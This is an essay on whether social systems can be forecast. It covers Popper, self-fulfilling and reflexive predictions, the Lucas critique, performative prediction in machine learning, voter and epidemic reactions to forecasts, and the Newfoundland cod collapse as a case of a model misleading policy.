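Popper thought social science should aim at predictions of this kind, and these results support him up to a point. Researchers can predict the effect of a message or a payment on a group of people much like those in earlier experiments. Governments most need conditional predictions about changes such as a new pension system, and there is far less evidence that anyone can make those.

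### What accuracy varies with

Accuracy usually falls as the horizon grows, mainly because the system has more time to change. How fast it falls depends on the system. The Covid-19 epidemic could change a great deal in twenty weeks, whereas a person's height or marriage tends to change little in six years.

Repetition lets forecasters learn how often something happens and how large their errors usually are, but not which cases will be exceptions. Births are among the most frequent events in social life, yet the best model in the Dutch contest missed a third of the people who had a child.

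Large groups are easier to predict than individuals because chance events in separate lives largely cancel out. If each of 10,000 people has a 15 per cent chance of having a child, the expected number of parents is 1,500, and chance alone will typically make the actual number differ from that by about 36, or 2.4 per cent. The Netherlands had about 169,000 births in 2020. A forecaster who predicted the same number for each of the next three years, the period of the Dutch contest, would have been wrong by about 6, 1 and 3 per cent.

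Forecasting for a larger group does not reduce the error caused by a change that affects everybody. If the chance of having a child rises from 15 to 16 per cent, the group of 10,000 will have about 100 more parents than forecast, and the proportional error will be the same in a group of ten million. Inflation is an average over millions of prices, but forecasters missed its rise in 2021 because so many prices rose together.

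Stability therefore seems to matter most for accuracy. The largest errors came when an epidemic accelerated, a war broke out in a peaceful place or an economy turned, which is when accurate forecasts would have been most valuable. This pattern supports Popper, since his three conditions explain both good and bad forecasts fairly well. The main exception is individual lives, which recur by the million and are still hard to predict. Popper's conditions leave out luck, which Hofman and colleagues cover better in their work on the limits of predictive accuracy.

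Complicated models have rarely beaten simple ones, which Edmonds can cite in support of his case. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a model with four variables predicted nearly as well as models with thousands, and in the first VIEWS contest most models did worse than a forecast of "no change". His demand for live tests also looks justified, because the conflict models did better in tests on past years than the earlier entrants had done in forecasting events that had not yet happened.

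The Covid-19 forecasts are evidence against the claim that social systems can't be predicted at all. For a year and a half, teams published them every week, before the outcomes were known, and the ensemble beat the baseline in every state. They also provide the good record that Edmonds said in 2020 no Covid-19 model had. One of the best models, from the University of Massachusetts, calculated how infection spreads through a population and had 37 per cent less error than the baseline. It shows that a model representing a mechanism can predict, but it was not agent-based, so its results don't show whether simulating separate people helps.

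Popper could accept all of this, because he was arguing about prophecies that cover generations, and almost none of these forecasts reaches beyond six years. Population is one of the few subjects with a longer record. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. That is a good forecast over 42 years, though for a very large group that changes slowly. Assuming steady growth of 1.8 per cent a year, roughly the rate of the 1950s, would have come just as close. Neither forecast would have shown growth speeding up in the 1960s and then slowing for the rest of the century.

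## Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasting an eclipse does not affect it, but the United Nations' population projections may have helped to slow the growth they described. Such projections alarmed many governments, which paid for family planning programmes from the 1960s onwards. Demographers disagree about how much the programmes reduced births.

A reflexive prediction changes the outcome it predicts by being published or used. It breaks Popper's condition of isolation, because a forecast about a society is itself an event in that society, and the forecaster's model usually leaves it out. Adding it to the model is hard because the forecaster then has to work out how people will react to a forecast that depends on how they will react.

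Keeping the forecast secret solves the problem only if nobody acts on it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that charges a loan applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks the applicant is likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely, even if the applicant never learns of the estimate.

### The Oedipus effect and the self-fulfilling prophecy

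In the legend behind Popper's term "Oedipus effect", the prophecy helps to cause the events it foretells. Popper's own example in *The Poverty of Historicism* is a forecast that fails because people believe it. If forecasters announce that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, anyone who believes them will sell on the third day, so prices will fall a day early.

*An epistemic free-riding problem?* (2004) quotes Popper's conclusion that social scientists influence society even when they are trying to find the truth, so we have to consider the effects of their claims as well as their truth. Popper once thought that this influence, which he called the Oedipus effect, separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he later noticed that expectations affect outcomes in biology too. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never reconciled the effect with his belief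 that all sciences share one method.

The best-known account of the effect is the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens others, and the bank fails.

The rumour works because banks lend out most of what people deposit. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million, and has $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans that will be repaid over many years. If depositors ask for more than $20 million at once, the bank has to sell loans in a hurry. If it sells them all at 70 cents on the dollar, it raises $56 million. It then has $76 million in total to repay $100 million, so the last people in the queue lose their money. Even depositors who know the rumour is false have a reason to withdraw their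 money before others do.

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must fail to see that their belief produced the result. Merton had already noticed that this protects the error. In a bank run, for example, whoever spread the rumour of insolvency can point to the bank's failure as proof. This is a difficulty for the tests that Edmonds recommends, because the rumour was a public claim about something that had not yet happened, and it came true, but it showed no understanding of the bank.

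Merton also gave the real example of white trade unionists in the United States who kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. As a result, many Black workers could find work only with employers whose staff were on strike. After unions in some industries admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from those industries. This supports Merton's view that exclusion led to the strikebreaking, because the unionists' explanation implied that it would continue even after Black workers were admitted.

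A theory can also become more accurate for a while because people use it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's work on the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Traders in Chicago began to use the formula in the 1970s, and prices moved closer to those it predicted. After the stock market crash of 1987, traders became more worried about large falls, and prices moved away again.

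Merton mentions the opposite case only in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy". In an earlier article (1936), he had suggested that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers was one, because socialists who believed it helped workers to organise, and the unions then slowed or prevented the decline. In *Philosophy and Ideology* (1963), Jordan thinks that Marx and his successors wanted their predictions to fulfil themselves, since people act together with more confidence if they believe history is on their side. Both accounts are plausible, so Marx's predictions may have made revolution more likely in some countries and less likely in others.

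A forecast is reflexive when people can change the outcome and have a reason to do so, even if the thing forecast obeys only physics. Merton says that self-fulfilling prophecies are peculiar to human affairs, and that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. But this is only because nobody has a reason to move the comet. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour, as practice for deflecting an asteroid on course for Earth. A forecast that an asteroid will hit Earth would be reflexive, because it would give people a reason to deflect it.

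### The reply of 1954

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economists could not forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In reply, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react can often allow for the reaction (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

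Suppose that a candidate would get 48 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a winner, so each point by which the published forecast falls below 50 costs the candidate 0.2 points. If the forecaster publishes *f*, the result is

48 − 0.2 × (50 − *f*), for any *f* below 50.

If the forecaster publishes 48, the candidate loses 0.4 points and gets 47.6, so the forecast is wrong. To find a forecast that comes true, we set the result equal to the published forecast, *f*. This gives 0.8*f* = 38, so *f* = 47.5. If the forecaster publishes 47.5, the candidate loses 0.5 points and gets 47.5.

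Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani showed that some forecast of a candidate's vote share must remain correct after it is published if voters' reaction is continuous, meaning that the result never jumps as the forecast changes gradually. A forecast of 0 per cent can't be too high, and a forecast of 100 per cent can't be too low. So as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the result minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since this difference never jumps, it must be zero somewhere, so at least one forecast matches the result exactly.

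Now suppose that the candidate's vote share drops suddenly when the forecast reaches 50 per cent. Voters give the candidate 52 per cent if the forecast is below 50, perhaps out of sympathy, and 48 per cent otherwise.

| Published forecast | Result with the gradual reaction | Result with the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 47 | 52 |
| 47.5 | 47.5 | 52 |
| 48 | 47.6 | 52 |
| 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 52 | 48 | 48 |

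With the jump, no published forecast is right. Even a forecaster who knew the voters' rule perfectly could predict the result correctly only by keeping the forecast private.

A continuous reaction to a forecast can cause nearly as much trouble as a discontinuous one. Suppose the result falls smoothly from 52 to 48 as the forecast rises from 49.9 to 50.1. A forecast of exactly 50 comes true, but a forecast of 49.9 is wrong by more than two points. The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but forecasters may not be precise enough to make it.

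There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that 5 per cent of a bank's depositors normally withdraw their money each week, but all of them will if a trusted forecaster says that more than 20 per cent will. Either "5 per cent" or "100 per cent" would then come true if published. The forecaster can't choose between them on grounds of accuracy, but the choice decides whether the bank survives.

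### What the theorem assumes

To use the theorem, a forecaster has to know what would have happened without a forecast (the 48 per cent) and how people will react to one (the 0.2). Both are hard to measure. Voters in modern elections always see forecasts, so there is no recent election without them for comparison. Voters also see many forecasts at once and may trust some more than others. Their reaction may change from one election to the next, or when they learn that the forecaster is adjusting for it.

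Mistakes about the reaction matter much less when the reaction is weak. If the true loss is 0.3 points instead of 0.2, a published forecast of 47.5 leads to a result of 47.25, an error of a quarter of a point. Polls usually miss by far more than that. Even a forecaster who ignored the reaction would be wrong by only 0.4 or 0.6 points. But with the jump at 50, misjudging where voters change their minds can cause an error of several points.

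### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out a similar problem with the models governments used to choose policies. Economists estimated how people had behaved under past policies and used those estimates to predict the effects of a new one. Lucas argued that people would notice the new policy and change their behaviour, so the old estimates would no longer hold. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) calls this critique a turning point in macroeconomics.

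Inflation and unemployment are the usual example. When prices rise faster than workers expected, their wages buy less, employers find it cheaper to hire, and unemployment falls. Suppose that workers are used to 2 per cent inflation, and that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a hypothetical economy, unemployment was 5 per cent in years when inflation was 2 per cent, and 4 per cent in years when inflation happened to reach 4 per cent. An economist who looks only at these records will conclude that each extra point of inflation reduces unemployment by half a point, and will predict that 6 per cent inflation would reduce it to 3 per cent. If the government acts on this prediction and keeps inflation at 6 per cent, unemployment may fall to 3 per cent for a year or so. Once workers expect 6 per cent inflation and bargain for wages to match, unemployment returns to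 5 per cent, with inflation 4 points higher than before.

Something like this happened in the United States, where unemployment rose from about 3.5 per cent in 1969 to 8.5 per cent in 1975, although inflation was higher in 1975. The 1973–74 rise in oil prices was also partly responsible, so the episode is not a clean test.

The Lucas critique is more serious for Popper than Morgenstern's argument, because it applies to the conditional predictions that Popper recommended to social scientists. "If inflation rises to 6 per cent, unemployment will fall to 3 per cent" is conditional and testable, but it fails because the relationship between inflation and unemployment changes when the government relies on it. In Popper's terms, using the relationship makes the system non-stationary.

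Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and what they know, because a new policy affects these less than it affects their habits. Many economists then assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the model's. This applies the 1954 idea to a whole economy, because economists have to find a forecast that remains correct when everyone believes it. The assumption also requires people to know a great deal about the economy, which many plainly don't.

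In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the articles that cited Lucas's paper and found almost no evidence that the problem it describes had undermined actual economic models. People may barely notice small changes of policy, and may take years to adjust to larger ones. Economists can therefore often rely on past behaviour to predict the effects of a small tax change, but they have much less reason to rely on it for a tax unlike any before.

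### Performative prediction

Computer scientists took up the problem in 2020, when Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for predictions that influence their own targets. They studied models that make thousands of individual predictions, such as credit scores, rather than a single forecast for a whole country. When a bank starts using a new credit model, applicants change their behaviour, so the data the bank collects afterwards differ from the data used to build the model. The usual response is retraining, which means refitting the model to the new data, putting it into use, and repeating.

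Retraining stops changing the model when it reaches a stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that its own use produces. In the election example, 47.5 is a stable point. If voters could repeat the same election many times, a forecaster who started at 48 and then always published the last result would publish 47.6, 47.52 and 47.504, approaching 47.5 without measuring the voters' reaction.

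This works because the reaction is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so retraining always converges if *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1. Here *ε* measures how much the data change when the model changes, *β* measures how sharply the measure of error responds to changes in the data, and *γ* measures how strongly that measure curves around its lowest point. When a forecaster publishes one number and measures squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that moving the forecast by one unit moves the outcome by less than one unit.

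Traffic forecasts can break this condition. Suppose that 480 cars would use a back road if a navigation service forecast 480, and that each additional car in the forecast deters 1.5 drivers. If the service first forecasts 500 and then uses each count as its next forecast, the counts are 450, 525 and about 412. Each forecast is further from 480 than the last, even though a forecast of 480 would be correct.

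The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the 2020 theorem's assumptions fails. Two recent results nevertheless go further than that theorem.

Perdomo showed in 2025 that a forecaster can always be right on average by choosing at random between forecasts, even when people's reaction to a forecast jumps. With the voters whose reaction jumps at 50, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49.9 or 50. The result would be 52 half the time and 48 the other half, for an average of 50, against an average forecast of 49.95.

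Each forecast would still be wrong by about two points, and Perdomo shows that such forecasts can be even less useful. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the published probability if that probability is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50 per cent and a figure just above it will be almost perfectly calibrated, but will have a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), the same as for always publishing 50 per cent. If the forecaster published 100 per cent instead, the event would happen 99 per cent of the time and the score would be 0.01.

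Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies cases where people react strongly to predictions. Suppose that people watch a video for 10 minutes because of its quality, plus 2 minutes for every minute that the website predicted, because the site shows videos with high predictions more prominently. If the website starts with a prediction of 0 and retrains on the resulting watch times, its predictions rise to 10, 30 and 70, and never settle. Hardt adds a penalty for large predictions. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 4, the predictions are 2.5, 3.75 and 4.4, and approach 5. The prediction for a video of twice the quality would approach 10, so the website would rank the two correctly.

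The settled predictions are not accurate, however. When the site predicts 5 minutes, people watch for 20. In this example the method shows which video is better but not how long people will watch. That is enough for recommending videos, but an election forecaster or a health ministry usually needs an accurate number. The website can also retrain every day, whereas national elections are years apart, and the voters and candidates change between them.

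Reflexivity also weakens the rule that a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the true probability. Suppose the chance that a viewer will like a film is 0.70 plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 0.5. The honest forecast is 0.75, because publishing it makes the true chance 0.75. Its expected score is 0.188, where lower is better. A forecaster who exaggerates and publishes 0.83 raises the true chance to only 0.77 but gets a better expected score, 0.183, because the exaggeration makes the outcome more certain. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that standard scoring rules generally stop rewarding correct forecasts when forecasts affect outcomes, and propose alternatives that work under certain conditions.

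### How voters react to forecasts

Biggs warns that self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to demonstrate because researchers have to know what would have happened if people had believed something else. The best evidence on elections comes from cases where different voters received different information.

Alan Gerber and colleagues ran an experiment before the 2010 US elections for governor. They showed some voters a poll that suggested a close race and others a poll that suggested an easy win. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race, but not whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little or no effect on turnout.

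Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes (2020) found larger effects when they tested forecasts that give each candidate's chance of winning. These forecasts made people surer of the result and confused many of them. People can easily mistake an 85 per cent chance of winning for 85 per cent of the vote. In a game with small sums of money at stake, players also voted less often when the forecast was lopsided. The game is weaker evidence about real elections than Gerber's experiments, but his did not test forecasts of this kind.

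Voters react much more strongly when the forecast is nearly certain. Until a reform in 2005, some French overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had revealed the winner of the presidential election. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) estimated that this knowledge reduced turnout there by about 11 percentage points, and that those who voted were more likely to choose the expected winner. These effects are close to the upper limit for election forecasts, because few forecasts before election day are as reliable as an exit poll.

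Lower turnout changes the result only if it affects one side more than the other. Suppose that 52 per cent of citizens support the leading candidate, and that 60 per cent of people on each side would normally vote. If a confident forecast persuades one in sixty of the leader's voters to stay at home, turnout on that side falls to 59 per cent and the leader's margin falls from 4 points to about 3.2. Forecasters can usually ignore this change of 0.8 points, because it is well below the average error of state polls, even in 2024, when they were unusually accurate. It can still matter to the candidates, since Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than 0.8 points each.

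### How people react during epidemics

People have stronger reasons to respond to an epidemic than to an opinion poll, and their response changes the outcome directly. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone data to track visits to more than two million American businesses in the spring of 2020. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and stay-at-home orders explained only 7 of those. Most people stayed away by choice, and more of them did so where more people had died.

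This is a response to news of deaths, which is easier to measure than a response to forecasts. The most famous forecast of the pandemic came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020. It estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public acted against the virus. The government ordered people to stay at home a week later, and the United Kingdom recorded fewer than 100,000 Covid-19 deaths that year. The forecast probably contributed to the decision, but ministers could also see hospitals in Italy filling up.

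An earlier case shows how a forecast can get too much credit for changing what happened. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have as many as 1.4 million Ebola cases by January if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic had fewer than 30,000 recorded cases. Foreign governments sent help on a large scale, but in Liberia new cases had already fallen sharply before most of the American treatment centres opened. Liberians had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, mainly because they could see what was happening around them.

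A frightening forecast may even make people less careful. Jesper Akesson and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom saw experts' high or low estimates of how infectious Covid-19 was. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to keep their distance from others, perhaps because they thought they would catch it anyway. But the experiment measured what people said they would do, and Goolsbee and Syverson's data suggest that fear kept many at home. A forecaster has to know the size of the reaction to apply the theorem of 1954, and these results leave even its direction in doubt.

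Forecasters can limit this effect in two ways. They can forecast only a short time ahead, as the teams that predicted Covid-19 deaths did, which leaves people little time to change the outcome. Or they can make conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified case in which the government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Any single published probability is then wrong, but a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government does.

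Making a forecast conditional works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the condition it names. If it frightens people into staying at home, there will be fewer cases without distancing rules than it predicted. The forecaster can add people's own behaviour to the conditions, but the forecast is then less useful to a minister who doesn't know how people will behave. Nobody can test a forecast whose condition is never met, so Imperial College's estimate of 510,000 deaths if Britain did nothing remains untested.

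### When reflexivity matters

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) recommends that people who use predictive models ask how strongly a model can change its surroundings and how serious the changes would be. Only the strength affects the model's accuracy. Reflexivity makes a public forecast fail when people can profit by immediately acting in ways that make it false. If everybody knew that a $100 share would be worth $110 next week, they would buy it today until it cost nearly $110, and the forecast rise would not happen next week. A tax office that published a list of the businesses it expected to catch cheating would have the same problem, because those businesses could stop cheating or hide it.

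Reflexivity is small when people can do little about the outcome or have little reason to try. A forecast of how many children will start school in four years has almost no effect on the number. Judging by Gerber's experiments, most election forecasts also have little effect on the result unless the race is very close.

People can also use reflexivity deliberately. A central bank that announces a 2 per cent inflation target hopes that firms and workers will believe it and set prices and wages accordingly, which makes the target easier to reach. Health officials who publish an alarming conditional forecast hope that people will act to prevent the outcome it describes. The public can't judge such forecasts by accuracy alone, since the central bank may be right only because people trusted it, and the health officials have succeeded if the disaster never happens.

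Reflexivity is also a convenient excuse for failed forecasts. Economists who wrongly predicted an American recession for 2023 could say that their warnings had made firms and policymakers more careful. *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics* lists reflexivity alongside outside influences and the number of interacting causes as reasons for doubting that economists can forecast well, so a failed forecast is weak evidence that people reacted to it. Forecasters who expect a reaction can say so beforehand, estimate its size, and name the behaviour that would show it. If firms did not cut their borrowing or build up cash after the warnings, the warnings did not prevent a recession by changing how firms managed their money.

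## How a model that looks predictive can mislead its users

A forecast that people trust can help them, as when a central bank's inflation target keeps prices steady, but it can also do harm, as when it leads a government to overestimate fish stocks. Edmonds and ní Aodha argue that models sometimes make things worse, and that analysts who want to inform policy can unintentionally cause confusion.

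### How careful modellers can mislead

Users can easily mistake a model's purpose, because a program built to explore an idea and a program built to forecast produce the same kinds of graph. Edmonds and Gershenson, in *Modelling Complexity for Policy*, add that a model can be exact in its calculations but vague about what they represent. Everyone who runs Schelling's segregation program with the same settings and the same random numbers gets the same result. But the program doesn't specify how many streets a grid square represents or how many months a step lasts, so it is as loosely connected to a real city as the phrase "a tidal wave of crime" is to a crime rate. A user who notices only the exact calculation may expect a forecast for an actual district.

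A model may also work in only one place. Suppose a town's engineers adjust a traffic model every month until its forecasts are accurate. Their adjustments may capture a lot about the town without explaining why people drive where they do. Engineers who copy the program for another town also copy adjustments that suit the first town's roads rather than their own.

Programs are easy to copy, and Edmonds and ní Aodha warn that officials and scientists take a model's wide use as a sign of its quality, which spreads it further. They also cite studies in which people were more confident in a piece of knowledge the further they were from the work that produced it. The person who wrote the program knows which numbers were guesses, but a minister who reads a two-page summary usually doesn't.

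A model's size and novelty can also impress people. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated flu from people's Google searches. Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues recall in *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* that it drew publicity but was quietly withdrawn around 2015, after it had picked up accidental correlations. Researchers later showed that a model with two parameters predicted flu better.

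A forecast can create a false sense of security by making preparation seem less urgent. Edmonds and ní Aodha think modellers and officials tend to focus on the most tolerable scenario and use the model to justify doing so. Officials may also set aside evidence that doesn't fit into a model, such as what local people have seen, because they prefer numbers.

Finally, a model can make a choice between values look like a calculation. Suppose a lockdown would save 1,000 lives and eliminate 20,000 jobs. To combine the two into one score, an analyst has to decide how many jobs a life is worth. The lockdown scores better than no lockdown only if the answer is more than 20, so the analyst has made the political decision, in a line of the program that few people will read.

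Officials and lobbyists also choose which models to use, so the models that reach the public are not a fair sample of those that exist. Edmonds and Gershenson describe a detailed simulation, built over three years, of a village in South Africa's Limpopo valley. In the simulation, HIV and the breakdown of social ties could make each other worse, and an influx of mine workers could add to the damage. The local authority disliked these findings and ignored them. In Britain, according to Derbyshire and colleagues, the gas-boiler lobby has used models extensively to slow the spread of heat pumps.

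### How "what if" becomes "what will"

A modeller may calculate what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour, and state that assumption when reporting the result. If somebody else then puts the curve on a slide as a continuation of past data, viewers will see a forecast unless they remember the assumption behind it. They may not know that the modeller never thought the assumption likely to hold.

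In 1972 a group known as the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a simulation of world population, resources and pollution. The book offered several "what if" runs, with caveats, but Edmonds and Gershenson say its overall message was unmistakably that disaster would follow unless people changed how they lived. They think the simulation could only illustrate possibilities, but because the group presented it as science, critics judged it as a predictive model. The critics found that some of its parameters needed careful tuning to produce the published curves. Edmonds and Gershenson call this criticism a little unfair, since rival models were no better.

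On 31 October 2020 the British government announced a second Covid-19 lockdown for England. At the press conference its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed a chart of winter scenarios from several research groups, all of which assumed no new restrictions. One curve reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December, and news reports led with that number. The scenario was already weeks old. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the start of November, when the real number was below 300, so anyone who checked it against that week's figures could see that it was wrong. A few days later Vallance told a parliamentary committee that he had presented it as a scenario, and regretted it if that had not come across.

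The official statistics regulator criticised the government that week for not promptly publishing the data and assumptions behind its figures. The scenario as a whole, like Imperial College's estimate of 510,000 deaths, can't be tested because the condition it assumed never held. But its starting point could be tested, and the people who prepared the slide could have dropped the curve.

Modelling can also make governments act too late. According to Derbyshire and colleagues, it arguably helped to delay Britain's first lockdown. A better model would not have settled how to respond. Polhill and Edmonds (2023), in *Cognition and hypocognition*, say that a simulation can estimate the deaths, hospital admissions and costs from different responses, but that politicians have to choose which response to adopt.

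### The Newfoundland cod

The main example in Edmonds and ní Aodha's paper is the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada. *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for the Canadian Parliament, puts the average yearly catch at about 250,000 tonnes in the century before 1950, with no obvious sign of decline. Then European trawlers began to fish the offshore banks where cod gather to spawn. The catch reached 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock collapsed. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and planned to rebuild the stock by letting boats take only about a sixth of the fish each year.

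That plan needed an estimate of how many fish there were. Government scientists based it mainly on how much commercial trawlers caught for a given effort and on a yearly survey by a research ship. *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, gives the scientists' own account of what went wrong. The trawlers' catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. The surveys always indicated fewer fish than the catch rates did, and the scientists usually settled on a figure about halfway between, though they had no good reason to give the two measures equal weight.

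Catch rates were misleading partly because the fleet was becoming more efficient. If the number of fish stays the same but crews get 10 per cent better at finding them each year, the catch rate almost doubles in seven years.

In 1986 the survey result suddenly rose. The scientists already doubted the low results of 1984 and 1985, because the water had been unusually cold in those years and the survey ship had also found fewer flatfish, even though few boats were catching them. The two measures now seemed to agree, and in 1987 the scientists estimated that there were about 1.5 million tonnes of cod aged four or over. The high survey result was a fluke, and later assessments put the figure for 1986 at only about 60 per cent of that estimate.

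The 1988 quota of 266,000 tonnes was 18 per cent of a stock of 1.5 million tonnes, but 30 per cent of a stock of 0.9 million. Edmonds and ní Aodha say the scientists had overestimated the stock by as much as a factor of two, while Baird and colleagues' figure implies a factor of about 1.7.

Inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats near the coast, had doubted the official estimates for years. According to Memorial University Library, their association sponsored a review of the government's calculations, the Keats Report, in December 1986. A federal task group produced its own study, the Alverson Report, in November 1987. A Fisheries and Oceans Canada newsletter listed the task group's explanations for the poor catches, which included changes in the cod's movements, slower growth of individual fish, overfishing by inshore fishermen in the south, and a slower recovery of the stock. But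 in the same newsletter, the minister announced "a slight increase in Northern Cod".

The scientists found the mistake themselves. With two more years of data and a less subjective method, they concluded in early 1989 that the quota should fall to 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000, which he said would "minimize job losses" and keep the stock about the same size.

The government also appointed an independent panel, which reported in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) that boats had been killing cod at more than twice the intended rate since 1977. The panel blamed poor data and overconfidence, and thought that scientists' "strong emotional and intellectual commitment" to the rebuilding plan had kept them from treating the fishermen's scepticism as a "warning flag". It called for an urgent cut in fishing but saw no immediate threat to the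 stock's survival. The minister refused to cut the 1990 quota further because of the hardship this would cause.

Even then, some scientists expected the stock to grow. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, from an American ocean research programme, predicted that it would, on the condition that catches stayed at around 200,000 tonnes. Recorded catches were 219,000 tonnes in 1990 and 150,000 in 1991, so the condition roughly held. Yet the weight of spawning fish fell from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to about 100,000 tonnes or less by 1992. On 2 July 1992 the government imposed a two-year moratorium on the fishery, which it did not lift until 2024.

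Edmonds and ní Aodha write that 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. This seems to include jobs outside the industry, because Emery reports that the fishery had supported about 31,000 jobs directly and indirectly, and that about 19,000 fishermen and plant workers qualified for emergency payments.

### How much to blame on the model

The model was only partly to blame for the disaster. From 1989 ministers had better advice but allowed more fishing than it recommended. Chisholm's thesis on the collapse examines how policy-makers manipulated weak science to serve other aims. But earlier forecasts had made the necessary quota cuts harder. In 1982 a federal task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987, but the actual quota never exceeded 266,000. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, say that optimistic long-term forecasts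 can lead an industry to build too many boats and plants. A minister who then cuts the quota puts more people out of work.

Emery's catch figures, in thousands of tonnes, make it less clear that the government should simply have listened to the fishermen.

| Year | Inshore catch | Total catch | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 113 | 230 | 230 |
| 1984 | 98 | 232 | 266 |
| 1986 | 72 | 251 | 266 |
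| 1988 | 101 | 269 | 266 |
| 1990 | 113 | 219 | 199 |
| 1991 | 60 | 150 | 190 |

The inshore catch fell while scientists thought the stock was growing, so the fishermen were right to complain. But by 1990, two years before the moratorium, the catch was back at its 1982 level. Anyone who relied on the inshore catch instead of the model would have had a good warning in 1986 but false reassurance in 1990. The government needed to compare the two kinds of evidence and find out why they disagreed.

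Researchers still dispute the causes of the cod collapse. Emery lists cold water, seals, foreign overfishing, misreported catches and the loss of capelin, a small fish that cod eat. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) concludes that increased fishing caused the declines. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, reported that assessment biologists had blamed natural deaths, but that the biologists' analysis had treated errors in the survey data as independent of one another. They built a model to test the biologists' conclusion. Carruthers (2024), in remarks for a parliamentary committee published by the fishermen's union, still contrasted an official account in which something unknown killed millions of fish with studies that pointed to trawling. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate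 the collapse* warns that researchers have not checked some of the supposed lessons of the collapse, including the one about catch rates, against the data.

The cod fishery is only partly a social system. The scientists were modelling fish, which don't react to published estimates, although fishers and ministers do. Edmonds and ní Aodha ask, if fairly simple fish models did this much harm, how much more a complicated and persuasive simulation of people might do. The worry seems reasonable, but officials might trust a simulation of society less than a stock assessment from their own department.

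The case is strongest as evidence that honest experts can mislead a government. For *The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (1991), Finlayson interviewed the scientists and others involved, and found them intelligent, sincere and deeply concerned about the fish. Finlayson argues that relations between the scientists, their department and the government shaped the estimates more than the scientists acknowledge.

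### Whether people can decide without predicting

A minister who had rejected the cod model in 1987 would still have had to set a quota, and any quota implies some belief about the fish. Even leaving it unchanged makes sense only if the stock can sustain the same catch again. In *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems*, Symons and Boschetti argue that every decision that isn't arbitrary depends on prediction in this way. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home is relying on an expectation about rain, even if they haven't seen a forecast. Without the model, the minister would still be relying on an expectation, but an unwritten one that nobody could check.

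Symons and Boschetti therefore want users to ask how a model compares with other models and other ways of predicting, rather than whether they can trust it. They count a model as useful if it rules out some futures. For example, nobody can forecast next August's weather in El Paso, Texas, in detail, but we can still rule out frozen pipes.

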